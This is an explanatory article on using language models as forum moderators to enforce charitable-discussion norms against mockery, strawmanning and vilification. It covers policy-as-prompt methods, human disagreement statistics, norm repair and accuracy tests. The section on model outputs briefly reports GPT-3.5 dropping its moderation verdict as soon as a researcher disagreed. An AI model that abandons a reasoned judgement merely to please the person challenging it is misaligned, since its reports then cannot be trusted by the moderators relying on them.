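# Can language models reliably enforce charitable discussion norms in heated forums?

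## What charitable discussion norms ask and how a language model applies them

Charitable discussion norms ask people in an argument to respond to the strongest plausible reading of what others said, and not to ridicule, misrepresent or demonise them. Forums for political, religious or philosophical disagreement often write these norms into their rules, and human moderators, many of them volunteers, enforce them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do part of this work. Given a forum's rules and a comment, the model judges whether the comment breaks a rule. A language model used this way is a moderator model, and its judgement that a comment probably breaks a rule is a flag, whether or not anyone acts on it.

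Suppose a resident writes on a town's forum, "The council should allow four-storey flats near the station. Rents have gone up by a third in five years because nobody is building." Four people reply. The first writes, "Ah, the YouTube school of town planning has sent us a graduate." The second writes, "I respect your view, but I can't agree that we should scrap planning rules altogether." The third writes, "People like you are a cancer on this town, and it won't recover until you're gone." The fourth writes, "This is a terrible argument and I'm sick of reading it. You put the rent rise down to a lack of building, and you never mention the 4,000 extra students the university took in over the same five years."

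The YouTube joke is mockery, which ridicules a person or view instead of answering it. The courteous reply about planning rules is strawmanning, which attacks a distorted, weaker version of what someone argued. The resident wanted taller buildings in one place and never proposed to scrap anything. The cancer remark is vilification, because it presents opponents as evil, less than human or a threat to be removed. The angry reply about the students does none of these things. It states the resident's claim correctly and gives a reason to doubt it.

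Charity therefore differs from civility, which is a matter of tone, and from low toxicity, which is what most automated filters have measured. Perspective, a well-known toxicity score from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that may drive people out of a discussion, according to the forum software maker Discourse. A filter using that definition would probably allow the strawman about planning rules and might well flag the accurate reply about the students.

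How often a rude tone and intolerant content occur separately depends on the material. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) labelled 2,030 internet memes separately for incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) and intolerance (content that attacks groups or pluralism, and so is close to vilification). Of these memes, 31% were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant. A perfect detector of rudeness would have caught about five in six of the intolerant memes, but about three in ten of the memes it flagged would have been tolerant. The memes came from a benchmark built around hate, so these rates are weak evidence about an ordinary forum. The study also did not look for polite strawmen, which a rudeness detector should catch much less often.

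### The principle and two forums' versions of it

Charitable discussion norms rest on what philosophers call the principle of charity. Neil L. Wilson named it in the late 1950s, in work on how to tell what a speaker's words refer to, and it has since become general advice for arguing. The Ethics Centre's *The Principle of Charity* gives a practical reason for it. Speakers can't spell out every assumption, so listeners have to fill the gaps, and defensive listeners fill them with foolish assumptions. Charitable listeners assume good faith, ask about whatever is unclear, and restate the other person's case in its strongest form before attacking it. They can still disagree and point out falsehoods.

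Hacker News' *Guidelines*, the rules of a large technology forum, tell people to "respond to the strongest plausible interpretation of what someone says" and not to a weaker one that is easier to criticise. The Motte's *Rules*, written for a forum whose members may hold very different beliefs, tell them to represent other people's views "in a way they would recognize". The strongest reading of a muddled comment may be one that its author would reject, so a reply to that reading would pass on Hacker News but arguably fail on The Motte. The Motte's rule also protects people outside the conversation, and a companion rule bars members from using the worst examples of a group to discredit the rest. Such a comment may quote its target accurately, so a model told to look only for misstatement would let it through.

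Both forums also have civility rules, which the reply about the students probably breaks. Hacker News, for example, advises people to shorten "That is idiotic; 1 + 1 is 2, not 3" to "1 + 1 is 2, not 3." It matters which rule a moderator model cites, because it would be fair to tell the writer that the tone is too harsh but false to say that the reply misrepresents the resident.

### From a written rule to an action

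The oldest way to automate a forum rule is a list of forbidden words. *LLM-Mod* (2024), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Reddit posts, describes how Reddit's AutoModerator does this. Moderators maintain a set of text patterns, and the tool removes posts that match. A pattern for "cancer" would catch the vilifying reply, but it would also catch threads about the local hospital that mention the disease, and it would miss the joke and the strawman. Trained classifiers came later. People label thousands of comments as acceptable or unacceptable, and the software learns a statistical boundary between the two. But as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier is never given the rule itself. It has to infer the rule from the labels, so a forum that changes its rule has to retrain the classifier.

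Policy-as-prompt removes that stage. The forum gives the model its rules as written instructions and edits the text when the rules change. The method takes its name from *Policy-as-Prompt*, a Spotify paper by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025). Some forums have little choice about moving towards it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day, and the advice on Discourse's support forum for communities that relied on Perspective is to use a language model.

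Classifiers still have some advantages. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its downloadable model for applying written policies, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on all content. Internally, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content its reasoning model examines. If those classifiers screen only for toxicity, a moderation system that enforces charity norms this way will miss polite strawman arguments, because they never reach the reasoning model.

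Under policy-as-prompt, moderators of the housing thread would start by wording the rule. "Be charitable" is too vague on its own, so they would add definitions and perhaps sample comments that follow or break the rule. Layout can also affect a model's output when it shouldn't. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which switching from paragraphs to bullet points, or changing capitals and spacing, altered what models produced. Some of the rule is also hard to put into words. The Motte's moderators call their rules very subjective and keep a catch-all rule for people who are obnoxious without technically breaking the others. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt cannot replace a community's own deliberation.

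Next the forum's software assembles the model's input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as q = instruction + policy + content, and its sample prompt adds the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, supplied the community's name, description and rules and the comment under review. *CoCoLoFa* (2024), which concerns fallacies in comments on news stories, supplied the story's title and the comment being answered. A model cannot use information the forum leaves out, so these choices limit which violations it can detect.

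The model then returns a label and usually a reason. It estimates the probability that the content violates the policy given that input, written P(y = 1 | q) in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. The forum can set a cut-off above which the comment is flagged, and a lower cut-off catches more violations but produces more false accusations. In *The Gray Area*, the model answered approve or remove and gave the number of any broken rule. The prompt in *CoCoLoFa* also allowed "unknown" when there was too little information, which seems the right answer when a comment may be a strawman but the original argument is missing. A stated reason gives a human moderator something to check, but it doesn't prove that the model's judgement is settled. In *LLM-Mod*, GPT-3.5 withdrew a verdict as soon as a researcher disagreed with it.

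Each forum decides what happens after a comment is flagged. The mildest action is pre-posting feedback, which the writer may follow or ignore. The software can instead send a note to a human moderator, hide the comment behind a click, or remove it. Discourse's plug-in for Perspective used the two gentler options, asking writers whether they really wanted to post and queuing doubtful posts for review. Mistaken advice delays the writer by a few seconds, while a mistaken removal keeps their comment out of the discussion, so a forum can tolerate far more mistakes from the milder actions. Moderators also do more than police comments. *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025) includes broadening a discussion and keeping it on topic in the list of moderator functions given to its annotators. A model that takes part in a discussion to improve it, without removing anything, is facilitating.

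Feedback that includes a suggested rewording risks changing the writer's meaning. In an example from *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024), the model reworded a reply asserting that "Democrats hate America" to begin "I agree that both Democrats and Republicans love this country". The new version is courteous but states the opposite of what the writer thinks. Hacker News forbids AI-edited comments, so feedback there would have to identify the fault without suggesting new wording.

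### What the model needs to know for each violation

Whether a reply is a strawman depends on the statement it answers. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Alex suggests less homework at weekends and is told that he thinks students should never study outside class. A fair reply would have addressed the narrower claim he made. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a contest in detecting propaganda techniques, gives the example of Mike, who says he believes in no gods, and Zebedee, who replies that Mike must then think the universe created itself. Zebedee's distortion is noticeable only when his reply is compared with what Mike said. Similarly, "I can't agree that we should scrap planning rules altogether" would be a fair answer to someone who had proposed exactly that.

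A model needs both the original argument and the summary of it to detect a strawman, but having both may not be enough. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites research in which people often failed to notice that a summary was a strawman, and other research suggesting that a strawman works better when its language stays close to the original. A model that judged summaries by shared vocabulary would approve such strawmen. GPT-3.5 had trouble even with the simpler task of identifying who holds a view. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post opinions they are willing to reconsider, posters must hold the view they post, but the model approved a post that reported a friend's opinion about running. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this example is better evidence of the task's difficulty than of how current systems perform.

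Mockery depends on tone and on what a group already finds funny, so the words themselves may be blameless. One comment in Vecchi and colleagues' collection ends "I apologise for not being up to your standards". Three quarters of the annotators thought it needed a moderator, but the trained model that the researchers had used to select comments predicted that it did not. Models can also flag harmless comments. GPT-3.5 flagged a theatrical complaint about the song "He's a Jolly Good Fellow" as derogatory to people who like it, and a pun on a joke forum as an attack on gay people. To judge the YouTube remark, a moderator would want to know whether the resident had been joking about learning planning from YouTube the week before. A regular member would know this, but a model can use that information only if the forum includes the earlier thread in the input.

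Whether a comment is vilifying depends on who it targets and how it portrays them. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026), a project to score the quality of parliamentary debate, gives examples from committees of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, where members called opponents a "fifth column" or likened them to terrorist organisations. "Fifth column" contains no rude word, but it is vilifying because it means traitors working from within and the targets were elected colleagues. "Terrorist" can be an accurate description of someone in a group that plants bombs, but it is vilifying when applied to the opposition's housing spokesman. Quotation is another difficulty, since a comment that repeats the cancer remark to condemn it contains every offending word. Still, the evidence is in the comment itself more often than with the other two violations, so a model that is given only the comment has a reasonable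 chance of judging it correctly.

### Review before posting, with a stock of overrides

*LLMs for online discussion moderation*, a proposal on LessWrong, a forum devoted to careful reasoning, combines these pieces. The host of a site describes its "community values" in a prompt. When a user clicks "post", the model checks the draft against those values, possibly with the conversation so far as context. If the draft passes, it appears immediately. If not, the model explains the problem and may suggest other wording, and the user can revise the draft or try to persuade the model to accept it.

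On its own, this is censorship by one website, by the proposal's own account. The main remedy is an override that lets a writer who thinks the model is wrong publish anyway by spending points from a limited stock. The number of points required might be fixed, or might rise with how far the model rates the comment as straying from the norms. Writers could get points from a weekly allowance, earlier comments that the model or readers rated highly, seniority, reputation or a gift from the host, or they could buy them. In the paid version, the comment goes online and also to a human moderator, who decides independently. The writer gets the stake back if the moderator agrees with the writer, so the writer is in effect betting against the model. The host can study where people spend their points and correct the prompt accordingly. A separate variant publishes every comment with ratings for qualities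 such as politeness, logic and charity, and lets each reader choose what to see.

In the housing thread, it would be good that the person angry about the students could use a point to be heard. But if users earn points through the model's approval, the people whose writing style it wrongly penalizes will have the fewest, even though they are the ones who need them. A flat weekly allowance avoids this problem, while selling points would create a different kind of unfairness. Overrides also only help when the model wrongly objects to a post. When it approves the polite strawman, nobody uses a point, so the host doesn't learn about the mistake.

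### Measuring accuracy and agreement

The counts in *LLM-Mod* show how the usual measures work. GPT-3.5 judged 744 Reddit posts. It flagged 62 of the 144 that broke a rule of their community and 46 of the 600 that did not. The researchers wrote some of the violations themselves or had ChatGPT draft them, and avoided any that a keyword could catch.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The share of flagged comments that really break the rule | 62 of 108 flags were right: 57% |
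| Recall | The share of rule-breaking comments that the model flags | It flagged 62 of 144: 43% |
| False-positive rate | The share of acceptable comments that the model wrongly flags | It flagged 46 of 600: 8% |
| F1 score | The harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1, which stays low if either is low | 57% and 43% give 0.49 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance | Model and labels agreed on 83% of posts, for a kappa of 0.39 |

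Precision depends on how common violations are, so the precision measured in a test does not carry over to a forum. Violations made up 19% of the posts in this test. Suppose they make up 2% of a real forum's comments, and that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Out of 1,000 comments, the model would then flag about 9 of the 20 violations and about 75 of the 980 acceptable comments, and precision would fall to roughly 10%. User reports can be just as unreliable. The Motte's moderators say they override more than 90% of the reports they receive.

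Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). In Herrmann and colleagues' study, two experienced annotators gave the same incivility label to 88% of memes, for a kappa of 0.77. One of them and a less experienced colleague matched on 71%, and kappa fell to 0.39, since two people labelling at random at the same rates would have matched on about half. GPT-3.5 also reached a kappa of 0.39, but with a raw agreement of 83%. Most of the posts it labelled were acceptable, so a model that flagged nothing would have agreed with the labels 81% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

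## How far people agree on what is uncharitable

When researchers report that a moderator model is 80% accurate, they mean it matched somebody's labels on 80% of the comments. If another careful person would have labelled the same comments differently, some of the model's errors are disagreements with one judge. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree about mockery, strawmanning and vilification.

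The closest measurement comes from D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*. They studied intellectual humility, which means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, and its opposite, intellectual arrogance. They adapted a codebook that other researchers had written for conversations about religion. Three trained coders, two undergraduates and a graduate student, applied it to comments on about 350 posts from eight US political subreddits, including r/Conservative and r/Liberal.

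Even after repeated discussion and revised definitions, the coders reached what the researchers call only moderate agreement, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.63 over the seven final labels. They worked through the first 50 posts together, then in rounds of up to 100, with two coders labelling each comment independently. After each round, the team calculated kappa, discussed the disagreements and rewrote definitions where necessary. They also dropped labels that fitted fewer than 1% of comments.

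Even that average overstates agreement on the labels most relevant to charity. Coders agreed closely on whether someone was seeking information (0.91) and whether they were presenting an opinion as their own (0.87), but agreement on the three arrogance labels averaged only 0.42. Agreement was 0.38 on respectful engagement with other perspectives, the label closest to charity.

| Label in the codebook | Nearest norm | Kappa | Chance that a second coder backs the first |
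|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising or tribalistic language | Against vilification | 0.67 | 69% |
| Condescending attitude | Against mockery | 0.36 | 40% |
| Close-minded absolutism | No exact match | 0.22 | 25% |
| Engages respectfully with diverse perspectives | Charity in general | 0.38 | 40% |

The last column converts kappa into the probability that one coder applies a label to a comment, given that the other has. If both coders use the label equally often, on a share p of comments, this probability is κ + (1 − κ)p. For condescension, kappa is 0.36 and the final labels give a share of 23 in 359 comments, or 6.4%, so the probability is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.064, or about 40%. When one coder found a comment condescending, the other would more often than not have disagreed. The two would still agree on about 92% of all comments.

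These figures are rough because each pair of coders shared only about 33 comments in a round of 100 posts. Only one or two of those would have been absolutist, so the 0.22 could easily have been much higher or lower. The ranking is still believable because agreement was higher for labels with more concrete definitions. The polarising label covers portrayals of opponents as inherently evil, less human or existential threats, which a coder can look for in the text. "Overbearing or dismissive" describes a manner, which is less concrete. A forum that bans vilification can probably expect its moderators to agree most of the time, but one that bans condescension should expect them to differ even after a lot of discussion.

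Agreement on vilification may also be lower than 0.67 among forum members. The codebook's example of polarising language describes "one party being led by a criminal trying to break our democracy". Some readers would call that an accurate warning. Three coders who had together spent about 40 hours on the task may agree about such language even if a forum's left-wing and right-wing members would not.

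To produce a reference set, all three coders reread everything and discussed each label until they agreed. The team's classifier had to match these consensus labels, which often differed from the labels the coders had chosen alone.

### Strawmen that people miss

The codebook has no label for strawmanning, and research on how people restate opposing views gives little reason to expect better agreement on that. In *The straw man effect* (2022), American supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the 2010 health insurance law, played a game with incentives in which they described the most common arguments for and against it, so each person stated one case sincerely and imitated the other. They were poor both at imitating their opponents and at telling genuine arguments from imitations.

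People can therefore strawman in good faith, and their allies may see nothing wrong with the result. The imitations were also generally less extreme than the real arguments, so a moderator who looks for exaggeration will miss many of them. More politically sophisticated people gave better accounts of their own side but not of the other, so recruiting well-read moderators may not solve the problem. However, the study covered only one dispute in one country, and it tested arguments in general circulation, whereas checking a reply against the comment directly above it should be easier.

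Stevens (2021) argues in *Fooling the Victim* that even asking the person whose view is at stake can fail to settle whether it was described fairly. The Motte's rule about describing views in a way their holders would recognise amounts to the same test. People who never fully worked out their reasons, or have forgotten some of them, may accept a distorted version of their view as their own. If the resident in the housing thread were told that "we should scrap planning rules altogether" goes too far, they might start defending that position. Stevens thinks adversarial argument makes this especially likely, and that cooperative argument doesn't reliably prevent it.

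Walton, in *The straw man fallacy*, defines a straw man as a misrepresentation of someone's commitments, and holds that those commitments depend on the type of conversation the speaker was supposed to be having. It would be unfair to hold the resident to every implication of "the council should allow four-storey flats" if they were thinking aloud in a casual thread, but it might be reasonable in a formal consultation. Two moderators can therefore agree on what the resident said and still disagree about what it commits them to.

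Other cases don't distort anyone's words. *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014) describes the weak man, which can present an opponent's argument accurately, and the hollow man, which attacks a view that nobody put forward ("some people round here would concrete over the park"). It also describes the iron man, which inappropriately reconstructs the other side's argument as stronger than it was. A rule that favours the strongest reading therefore needs a limit. Hacker News sets one with the word "plausible", but people will draw that limit in different places.

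Barnoy, Freiman and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Violations in Online Discourse*, found a similar division in what users want moderators to do. Users reacted fairly consistently to breaches of civil norms but disagreed widely about removing breaches of epistemic norms, which govern how people handle knowledge and evidence. Strawmanning looks like an epistemic breach, and vilification looks like a civil one. Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary of the research, *What content is "toxic" enough to justify removal?*, recommends swift removal for many civil breaches but suggests context, friction, counterspeech or labels for epistemic ones. That seems right for strawmen, because a note under the reply saying "the proposal was for flats near the station" repairs most of the damage, whereas removal depends on a judgment that many members may not share.

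### Moderators of the same forum

Moderators also disagree with one another, even though they know a forum's rules and history better than outside coders and survey participants do. r/ChangeMyView is a good place to check this because its moderators keep detailed guidelines and usually explain removals in public. For *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023), four of the forum's 19 moderators judged 134 old comments, with two moderators judging each comment. The pairs disagreed on about one in seven comments (the published figures range from 13% to 16%). About a quarter of the moderators' verdicts also differed from what the forum had actually done. The researchers chose the comments to cover many routes through the moderation system, so the rates for everyday comments could be quite different.

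*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, cites an audit of another large discussion subreddit in which moderators disagreed on 23% of comments, with a kappa of 0.46. If those rates are typical, a model that matches one moderator's decisions 80% or 85% of the time agrees with that moderator about as often as another moderator would, and a model that matches them 98% of the time was probably tested on easy comments.

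Ordinary members agreed even less. The 2023 study also surveyed 798 r/ChangeMyView users, who rated four of the five rules above 4 out of 5 on average. But when two users judged the same reported comment, they reached opposite conclusions 30% of the time. For comments reported as rude or hostile, they reached opposite conclusions in 87 cases and agreed on removal in 54. Users' opinions correlated weakly to moderately with the moderators' decisions, at between 0.15 and 0.45 depending on the rule. Showing users the text of the rules didn't significantly improve the match, which suggests that the wording has no single clear reading.

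The least popular rule, at 3.5 out of 5, is the one closest to charity. Under it, members may not accuse each other of arguing in bad faith and should ask clarifying questions instead. One moderator said the team adopted it because so many users did not accept that such accusations were inherently rude. The moderators were trying to teach a norm that the community didn't already hold, so users' disagreement is part of the reason for the rule. A forum in that position should not calibrate its model to majority opinion.

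People also have trouble telling which cases will be contentious. *Venire* recruited 34 Reddit users who don't moderate r/ChangeMyView to apply its rudeness rule, and paid them a bonus for predicting whether at least five of six other raters would agree. They were right 62% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that about 39% of the cases were contentious, so always predicting consensus would have been right about 61% of the time. A moderator's feeling that a case is clear-cut is therefore weak evidence that colleagues would agree. Five of the eight moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed thought disagreements were rare in their communities, but the one from r/ChangeMyView said that moderators very rarely learn of each other's decisions.

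Moderation logs show the same problem on a larger scale. *The Gray Area* covers 4.3 million log entries from 24 mostly political or controversial subreddits, and finds contradictory decisions by different moderators in about one case in seven. Many of these disputes are people reversing decisions made by software, such as a keyword filter for racism that removed a joke by a self-described "europoor". Such cases inflate the figure as a measure of human disagreement, but the logs also miss some disagreement, because a dispute appears in them only if a second moderator reviews the decision. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech and harassment were also over-represented among disputed cases, while disputes over formatting rules were uncommon.

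When one human moderator reversed another in those logs, the one who reversed had on average 51 days' more experience. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting novices, but senior moderators could equally feel freer to overrule people. Either way, treating the final action in a log as the correct label, as *The Gray Area* does, partly measures which moderator acted last.

### What norm repair adds

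Moderators work in a way that puts less weight on any single verdict. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026, *Frontiers in Communication*) reports on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversee 123 subreddits. Theories of deliberation prize civility, rationality and equal participation. The moderators generally shared the first two values, but they put excluding people who act in bad faith ahead of equal participation. By bad faith they meant repeatedly refusing to repair a breach of the norms.

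The term "repair" comes from conversation analysis, the study of how talk proceeds turn by turn, and refers to how people sort out a mishearing or misunderstanding. In moderation, a member breaks a rule, a moderator issues a warning or a temporary ban, and the member responds. Goddard (2024) introduced this model in a doctoral thesis, *Assessing the quality of online dialogue*, and found that moderators cared less about the violation than about the intention behind it. A warning helps them learn what the member intended and gives the member a chance to put things right.

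In the housing thread, a moderator might tell the person who wrote the polite strawman that the resident had proposed flats near the station, and ask them to respond to that. Someone who had misread the comment will probably fix the reply, whereas posting the same distortion three more times is evidence that it was deliberate. *The straw man effect* suggests that many strawmen are sincere, so asking for a correction is a much better test of intent than scrutinising the original wording.

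This test requires a record of earlier warnings and of what the member did next, so a model that applies a rule comment by comment can't run it. Precision and recall on single comments also wouldn't measure whether anyone follows up, and even a correct warning does little good without follow-up.

Relying on repair is a problem when people disagree about whether there was a breach. Suppose a moderator wrongly calls a reply condescending, which would probably happen often, given the agreement figures. The writer sees nothing to repair and refuses, and the refusal then counts as evidence of bad faith. After three such warnings, a person with an unpopular view or an unfamiliar style could be excluded from the forum without having broken a rule. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because they record only how moderators describe their own work, and the people they excluded may describe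 it differently. The process has to at least let people answer a warning with "I don't think I did that" without counting it as a second offence.

There is some indirect evidence that members prefer gradual responses. On r/ChangeMyView, moderators usually go straight to removal, but they tend to warn first under the rule on awarding points for changing someone's mind. Users' opinions correlated most strongly with moderators' decisions on that rule, and Koshy and colleagues suggest the warnings as a possible reason. The rule also matters less than the others, since the points are only decorative. Software can support repair without judging anyone's sincerity. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (Doan and Seering, 2025) presents ApoloBot, which helps members of communities on the chat platform Discord apologise after they have caused harm.

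### Justified anger and ridicule

Some critics object to civility norms altogether. They argue that civility may require people to tone down appropriate anger and conform to unjust arrangements they should be changing. It can also favour avoiding hard subjects such as racism. D'Alonzo and colleagues cite both arguments as reasons to aim for something other than civility. A related worry is that the rules favour people who are already comfortable, since a landlord can discuss a rent rise calmly more easily than a tenant can.

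*Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (Puschmann, 2026) used a language model to classify 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. Public speakers mostly wrote in a civil, rational and constructive way. Other users were more often uncivil, but they also engaged more with each other and showed more humour and negative emotion. This is some evidence that a civility rule would mainly affect the second group. It doesn't show that their anger was justified, and part of the difference between the groups may come from how the model classifies informal language.

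Defenders of civility reply that uncivil speech silences people too. *The Cost of Rotten Speech* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, says that civility enables meaningful speech, and that the aim is not to sanitise disagreement or avoid uncomfortable truths. That is a fair point about abuse, but it leaves open how a moderator should treat someone who is furious and correct.

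Charity rules can be defended better, on the grounds that they restrict misrepresentation and not emotion. D'Alonzo and colleagues similarly describe intellectual humility as independent of tone. This defense works well for strawmanning, because the accuracy of a summary doesn't depend on how its author feels.

In practice the separation is less clear. The absolutism label covers strong, definitive language that doesn't acknowledge other perspectives, and the codebook's example puts words in capitals. A tenant who writes "Nobody should EVER have to live with black mould" could get that label without misrepresenting anyone. A forum that wants to protect justified anger should therefore leave absolutism out of its rules. The low kappa is another reason to leave it out.

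The answer doesn't work for mockery as it stands, because ridicule can quote its target accurately. The joke about the YouTube school of town planning doesn't misstate the resident's argument. A ban on mockery therefore needs a different justification, which is that people use the joke instead of responding to the argument. That justifies banning only ridicule that replaces a response, which is a narrower rule than most people would expect. Suppose someone objects that new flats would bring more cars, and a tenant replies, "Then let's close the hospital too. Think of the parking." This is ridicule, but the tenant is also arguing that the same reasoning would count against things everybody wants, so the rule should allow it.

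r/ChangeMyView already has a rule of roughly this form. Its moderators remove comments that are only jokes, but allow humour inside more substantial comments. This protects much of the satire that people without status use against people with it, and it gives moderators a question about content to settle before they consider tone. They will still disagree about whether a given joke contains an argument, and some writers will add a token sentence of substance to an insult. The rule also does nothing for the person whose anger comes out as a single bitter joke, so on that point the critics are right.

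## Accuracy tests against human labels

The accuracy test closest to a charity rule used Reddit comments that D'Alonzo and colleagues had labelled for intellectual humility and arrogance. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, to classify each comment as humble, arrogant or neutral. They included the codebook's definitions in the prompt, but no sample comments, and told the model to choose neutral when in doubt. They compared its answers with the coders' consensus labels, which were humble for 75 comments, arrogant for 55 and neutral for 229.

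| Classifier | F1, humble | F1, neutral | F1, arrogant | F1, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Perspective | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Random guessing | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The overall score of 0.74 overstates how well GPT-4.1 would enforce a rule, because the average weights each label by how common it is, and almost two thirds of the comments were neutral. Precision was 0.55 and recall was 0.58 for arrogance. These figures imply that the model labeled about 58 comments arrogant, and that the human coders did not label about 26 of those arrogant. The model called about 40% of the arrogant comments neutral and fewer than 2% humble.

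Perspective has no arrogance score, so the team trained a simple statistical model to predict the three labels from five of Perspective's scores, including insult, curiosity and respect. That model scored 0.23 on arrogance, not far above random guessing. A forum that relies on Perspective to catch condescension would probably gain a lot from a prompted language model, even one that misses two arrogant comments in five.

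Some of GPT-4.1's apparent mistakes come from the human labels. In one comment, a user accused another of supporting paedophiles and called him disgusting, yet the comment's final label was neutral. The coders had marked it as a personal attack, then dropped that category because it was rare, which left the comment with no label. In other cases the model reacted to words the writer was quoting. One comment repeated someone else's abusive remark and added only "IKR" ("I know, right"). The coders attributed the abuse to the person quoted. A moderator could reasonably blame the person who quoted it too, but forum software can at least mark for the model which lines are quotations.

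The published score may also be too high. The team tested many prompts and several models on the same comments used for the final figures and kept the best combination, so part of its lead may be luck. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model. With one prompt taken straight from the codebook, the weighted F1 was 0.69 for GPT-4.1, 0.60 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.52 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A forum that uses a published prompt with a different model can't assume it will get the published accuracy.

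Scores were lower still when the team asked the models for the codebook's specific labels, such as condescension or tribalistic language. No combination of model and prompt got a weighted F1 above 0.52. Forum rules are similarly specific, so a model may correctly flag a comment but cite the wrong rule to its author.

This accuracy was good enough for the researchers' purpose. They scored comments as −1, 0 or 1 and averaged each user's scores, so errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Averaging doesn't help when a forum flags individual comments, because a single error can get a person's fair comment flagged.

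The same distinction applies to the study of German climate debate on X by Puschmann and three co-authors. They tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on two groups of qualities from deliberation theory. The first covers the classic virtues of rationality and civility, and the second covers forms of expression such as emotion and storytelling. The second group is harder for software to detect because the cues are often implicit and some of the qualities are rare, but the researchers concluded that language models capture it reliably. For the main analysis they chose the model with the best balance of accuracy, size and computing cost, so a forum with a larger budget might do better.

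This is encouraging for measuring debates, and the researchers propose deciding which debates need counterspeech as one use. It is weaker evidence that a model could enforce a rule against mockery, because the model would have to recognise humour and also decide whether the joke takes the place of an answer. The YouTube joke and the one about closing the hospital would both count as humour.

### Personal attacks and quieter unkindness

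Language models do better at detecting open abuse than arrogance. *When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (2025) tested twelve models on personal attacks, aggression and toxicity. Their F1 scores for personal attacks ranged from about 0.73 to 0.88, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.56 for arrogance.

Much of that gap arises because attacks were more common in one test than arrogance was in the other, and F1 rises when the target category is more common. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 44% of the comments in the attack test were attacks, whereas only 15% of D'Alonzo and colleagues' comments were arrogant. GPT-4.1 wrongly labelled about 9% of the non-arrogant comments as arrogant. If it had kept the same error rates on a set in which 44% of comments were arrogant, its F1 would have been about 0.68, slightly below the weakest score for personal attacks.

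*PluRule* (2026), a benchmark built from the rules of 1,989 Reddit communities, gave a similar result. Models detected violations of widespread rules, such as those on civility, more easily than violations of rules specific to one community. A forum's model is therefore likely to be better at catching the cancer remark than the joke about the YouTube school of town planning.

*GASTON* (2026) gives an example of a hurtful comment that a model missed. The comment, posted in r/BodyDysmorphia, a community for people distressed about their appearance, reads like a compliment but works as an unhelpful comparison, which broke the rule "Be Kind". BERT, a small language model from 2018, was given only the text and didn't flag the comment, while models that also had information about the community did. BERT is a weak baseline, and a current model might well catch the comment if the prompt named the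 community and the rule. The example still shows why the prompt should include both.

### Strawmen without the original argument

Researchers usually test strawman detection as part of a larger task, in which a model identifies the logical fallacy in a short text. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) tested models on five datasets that together cover 29 types of fallacy. Its main measure was macro-F1, which averages F1 scores across categories so that rare fallacies count as much as common ones. With a plain instruction, GPT-4 scored between 0.11 and 0.50, depending on the dataset.

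Adding definitions of the fallacies to the prompt raised GPT-4's score by at most 0.04 on any dataset and lowered it on one. This is discouraging for policy-as-prompt, where the forum supplies mostly definitions. GPT-4 could presumably already name and define the fallacies but had trouble recognising them.

Jeong and colleagues did much better with a longer procedure:

1. The model writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning and a statement of its goal.
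2. It turns each of these into a question about the text.
3. It tries to classify the text with each question in turn, and the software records how confident it is.
4. It classifies the text a final time, with all three questions and their confidence ranking in the prompt.

This raised GPT-4's score from 0.50 to 0.83 on general dialogues and from 0.11 to 0.71 on climate news. The score rose only from 0.19 to 0.20 on propaganda in news articles. It tripled to 0.76 on texts about COVID-19, but every accuracy figure published for that dataset is a multiple of one fourteenth, so the test probably contained only about 14 texts.

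For strawmen, the question based on a counterargument was relatively useful. But the model wrote the counterargument, like everything else in the procedure, from the suspect text alone, without the argument that text was supposed to answer. A model tested this way can learn what strawmen tend to sound like, but it can't check whether a particular reply misrepresents the original argument.

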